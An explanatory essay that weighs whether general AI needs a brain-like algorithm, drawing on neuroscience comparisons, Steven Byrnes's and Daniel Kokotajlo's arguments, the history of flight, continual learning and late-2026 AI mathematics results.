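The study is good evidence that architecture matters. A convolutional network's way of handling small patches of an image seems to produce much of the resemblance by itself. The comparison did involve some learning, because the researchers had to fit the networks' activity to the brain data. Having more units can improve such a fit, but adding units should then have helped the other architectures too.

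The study is also evidence against treating resemblance to the brain as a sign of a shared learning algorithm, because the untrained networks had not learned anything. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained convolutional network matched the primary visual cortex better than a trained one, even though it got only 10 percent of test images right and the trained one got 75 percent. The untrained network's correlation with the brain data was only 0.053, so neither network resembled that area closely by this measure.

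*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* extended the idea with an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that resemble the visual cortex. Even with random weights, the networks it found matched the brain better than networks trained to classify images. Some also became competitive classifiers after ordinary training, so searching for resemblance to the brain can lead to useful designs.

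Training also affects how closely a model resembles the brain, at least for transformers. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Meta's researchers varied the architecture, training and images of a family of vision transformers, and all three affected the resemblance. A network can therefore become more brain-like through its architecture, its training or both, so it is hard to infer any one mechanism from the resemblance.

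A better example of a shared learning rule is temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a prediction of future reward whenever a newer prediction differs from it. If an animal expects a reward of 5 and then sees something that raises its expectation to 8, the error is +3. Computer scientists developed this rule in the 1980s, and neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond much like this error signal. But the computer scientists had partly based the rule on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, so the two findings were not fully independent. The rule is also only one part of a learning system, and AI researchers already use it.

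### Byrnes's case for a brain-like route

Steven Byrnes expects AGI to be brain-like but does not think building it requires copying neurons. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (Byrnes, 2020), he argues that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can understand what it does and why, then write ordinary code that does the same thing.

His favourite example is the 30-neuron circuit that produces a rhythm in the lobster's gut. Neuroscientists still cannot fully explain how it works after decades of study, although a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code.

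Byrnes expects brains to be full of such puzzles, because evolution uses whatever works. In a 1996 experiment, the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to design a circuit on a programmable chip. The circuit worked with only 37 logic gates, partly through electrical side effects that no engineer would have chosen, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Neurons also have many side effects that evolution could use. Understanding all of them could take centuries, but Byrnes thinks AI researchers can ignore most of them.

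Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, where he thinks any useful trick must help with prediction, planning or something similar. Inborn reactions may have no such simple explanation. For example, a reflex could persist because it helped human ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in only 499. Byrnes therefore expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the whole nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. When a reader objected that he was using "principles" in two senses, he clarified that he was comparing an explanation of some known abilities with a complete account of everything a nervous system evolved to do.

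Another reader argued that competitive AGI would eventually need chips with artificial neurons that fire in pulses, because ordinary chips use too much energy. Byrnes replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so the computer would use 200 kilowatts, which would cost $14 an hour at seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

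The argument for rewriting circuits also weakens any claim that AGI needs the brain's algorithm. Byrnes wants to keep the brain's high-level algorithms and data structures and replace everything beneath them. But if only a circuit's useful effects matter, an engineer could also replace the algorithm with any other that has the same effects. For example, a sine function or a simple counter could produce the lobster's rhythm. The neocortex's learning algorithm may have no equally good substitute, but the argument gives no reason to rule one out.

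Byrnes is mainly forecasting how people will build general AI. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that large language models lack. He says the human cortex shows that such a core exists. He cites the small genome, the short time since humans split from chimpanzees and the range of things people have invented as evidence that it is fairly simple. He thinks people will probably find the core within 5 to 25 years, and that training a human-level system could then take about as much hardware as one gaming computer.

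Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could exist even though nobody has found it, because people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A million-dollar prize had not led to a proof when he wrote, but that did not mean the proof had to be complicated.

One reader of *Foom and Doom 1*, who had built models of the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help to select actions), replied that language models already do something like the cortex's job and mainly lack an equivalent of the brain's deeper parts. If so, AGI could be a language model with some additions. Byrnes is sceptical, because AI researchers already know about and use the main kinds of learning in those deeper parts.

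Byrnes could be right that a brain-like design will come first, even if others would also work. A stronger reason to expect this is that the brain is the only general intelligence everyone agrees on, so copying its methods relies on the fewest assumptions. But even if language models never become AGI, as he believes, that would rule out only one family of designs. To show that AGI requires a brain-like algorithm, he would have to rule out all the others, and he does not try to. He treats whether brain-like AGI would be good for humanity as a separate, open question.

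### Birds and aircraft

One argument that general AI doesn't need a brain-like algorithm is that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Zador replied that aeroplanes cannot do everything a bird does. Others have drawn different conclusions from the history of flight.

*Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* uses an analogy with flight to argue for brain-inspired AI. The Wright brothers spent a lot of time watching birds, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built a machine with wings. A plane is therefore much more like a bird than like a blimp, a soft airship that floats because it is lighter than air. Bird wings have feathers, fold in the middle and flap, but like aircraft wings, they produce lift when air moves past them.

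Blimps and rockets also show that flight does not require wings. Whether an aircraft has to resemble a bird, and how closely, depends on what it has to do. Engineers can answer both questions because they have a theory of lift. Researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence with which to distinguish the features of the brain that matter, like a wing's shape, from those that are incidental, like feathers.

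In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that powered flight had depended mainly on how much power an engine produced for its weight. Data that an assistant collected on historical engines showed that people achieved flight at around the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Engine progress therefore seems to have roughly determined when powered flight arrived, though the Wright brothers' insights may explain why they were first.

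Better engines also made good design less important. With an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, even a crude craft with a few rotors could fly. Kokotajlo thinks that more computing power could similarly make up for not knowing the brain's tricks. It would make a working design easier to find, though it would not make every bad design work, just as a huge engine would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly. He calls the history of flight weak evidence because it is a single case, and he would like a study of other inventions with biological counterparts.

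### What the brain's complexity does not show

Some people make the opposite mistake and infer from the brain's complexity that AGI must be far away. They name something the brain does that AI doesn't, note that evolution took a long time to produce it, and conclude that engineers will too.

Kokotajlo mainly objects that the brain would look just as complicated even if AGI were easy. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough, evolution would not have produced it, because a brain that large would use too much energy and make birth even more dangerous. Evolution also could not extend childhood tenfold to provide more training, since too many children would die before they could reproduce. It could, however, test improvements on millions of animals over millions of generations without extra resources. Some of the brain's complexity may also serve to make people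 want food, safety and children, and AGI would not need those desires to be capable.

The brain's complexity is weak evidence that AGI needs to be equally complicated. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AGI needs that much complexity. Evolution might have a 99 percent chance of producing a complicated brain if AGI does need it, and a 95 percent chance if it doesn't. Learning that the brain is complicated would then raise the person's estimate from 50 to 51 percent.

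The size of the genome isn't good evidence that AGI must be brain-like, because humans would probably have much the same genome whether the brain's algorithm was the only one that worked or one of a thousand.

According to Kokotajlo, a sound argument that AGI is far off has to show both that AGI needs some feature of the brain and that engineers won't work out that feature soon after they have enough computing power. He thought the brain's efficiency with data was one of the better candidates, but he was not convinced. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can model the human brain and mind perfectly. That follows only if AGI needs such a model, so they also treat the brain's way of being intelligent as the only one.

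Even if AGI requires a major new advance, it need not be distant. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. To estimate how soon another advance as important as the transformer might come, he uses the rule of thumb that if the last one came *T* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the chance of another such advance within three years would be 3/12, or 25 percent. This estimate is crude, but it does not depend on how complicated the brain is.

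### AI results from late 2026

AI produced some of its most impressive results in mathematics in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

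The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

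In Byrnes's example, seventeen million lines are enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a much shorter and quite different proof may exist. The first solution that people find, like the one evolution found, sets an upper limit on how complicated a solution has to be.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the full architecture of its leading models. Alexander traces the family they belong to through multi-layer neural networks, modern deep learning and the transformer, and then through training on human feedback and the use of extra computation to reason before answering. Only some of these ingredients came from neuroscience:

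| Part of a typical language model | Similarity to the brain | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Units joined by weights | Learning changes the strength of connections | A unit is far simpler than a neuron |
| Attention, which lets the model use earlier words | Both pick out relevant information | The model can compare a word with thousands of earlier ones at once |
| Backpropagation | Both can learn from errors | The method did not come directly from neuroscience, and its role in the brain is disputed |
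| Reinforcement learning | Dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward | The rewards are often ratings or automatic checks of an answer |
| Weights that stay fixed in use | None | Synapses change throughout life |

Artificial neural networks loosely resemble the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) notes that imitating a single biological neuron takes an artificial network of five to eight layers. It also quotes the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris, who describes AI research as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

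If "brain-like" means using the brain's main data structures and learning rules, language models do not qualify, and their success in mathematics shows that some of the hardest intellectual work people do needs no brain-like algorithm. The term could also cover transformers because they are neural networks, but nearly every AI system engineers now build would then meet the requirement, so it would be almost useless as a guide to design.

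This is strong evidence about mathematics and weaker evidence about general intelligence. A computer can check a proof in Lean automatically, so a model can try many ideas and find out which work. Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI can found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Feedback on that task is slow and often ambiguous. Alpöge also guided the search for the proof, so the proof does not show what Claude would have done alone. Still, the results leave fewer abilities that might require a brain-like algorithm.

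### Continual learning

Continual learning is the ability people most often say AI still lacks. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it. The model then learns nothing lasting from its conversations, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains. In people, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones, while the neocortex changes more slowly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the lack of anything like this in AI as a major obstacle, perhaps the biggest, to general-purpose AI.

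Byrnes argues this with a thought experiment in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026). Suppose developers removed all linear algebra from a model's training data, then gave the trained model some linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books. Ideas in linear algebra depend on one another, and eigenvectors, for example, make no sense without matrices. A student's synapses change over weeks of study, so sentences the student couldn't understand at first start to make sense. The model's weights don't change, so it has to make sense of the textbooks and its own notes from scratch for every word it produces.

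One reader replied that written notes can replace much of what changing a model's weights does. Within a single pass through the network, information can move only from lower layers to higher ones, which limits how many reasoning steps the model can take in a row. But the model can write down a conclusion and read it again at the lowest layer. With 100 layers and 10,000 written tokens, it could take up to a million steps in a row. Training could also reward the model for writing explanations that it can easily use later.

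Byrnes answers that such notes are only more pages of the textbook. Each token also carries little information, less than 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The model can also reuse some of its earlier internal results, but each layer can use only those from the layers below it.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that stored results can greatly extend what a model can do, because its 17 million lines are almost certainly too many for a model to read at once. Byrnes could reply that the proof may rely mostly on concepts that were already in Claude's training data. It is hard to tell, because Alpöge released the proof without a conventional paper to explain it.

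Even if AGI needs continual learning, it may not need the brain's version. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write and use their own memories, with a length penalty to keep the memories short enough for the model to read, though its author had not tested the idea. Other methods change the model's weights. In February 2026 the company Sakana described a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for a language model. Another method uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees examples of a new skill, and the student learns to give the same answers without seeing the examples.

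Byrnes does not think Sakana's method is real continual learning, but he accepts that a system built around a language model might achieve it. The learning would then come from the code that keeps updating the weights. Such code would not have to imitate a hippocampus. The argument that general AI needs continual learning would therefore support a brain-like algorithm only if no other method worked.

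### What the brain can still contribute

Neuroscience has given AI researchers several good ideas. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections in the brain grow stronger with use, and this inspired the perceptron of 1958, an early neural network that learned by adjusting its weights. Convolutional networks owe part of their design to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found that a cat's visual system responds to increasingly complex features from one stage to the next. Engineers took a simplified principle from each and left out most of the biology.

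Some researchers are now looking for other features of the brain that could improve AI. Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle University found in preliminary work that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. The group also suggests that an artificial counterpart to neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, could help networks learn continually. Each added detail requires more computing power, so Ramaswamy thinks researchers need to work out how much biology is worth including.

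Studying the brain may also help make AI safe. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone suggests that some of the most relevant ideas for giving AI good goals will come from studying how the brain's steering subsystem trains the rest of the brain. Understanding how crude inborn signals help produce friendships, ambitions and moral beliefs could help researchers train an AI's goals, even if its learning algorithm had little in common with the neocortex's.
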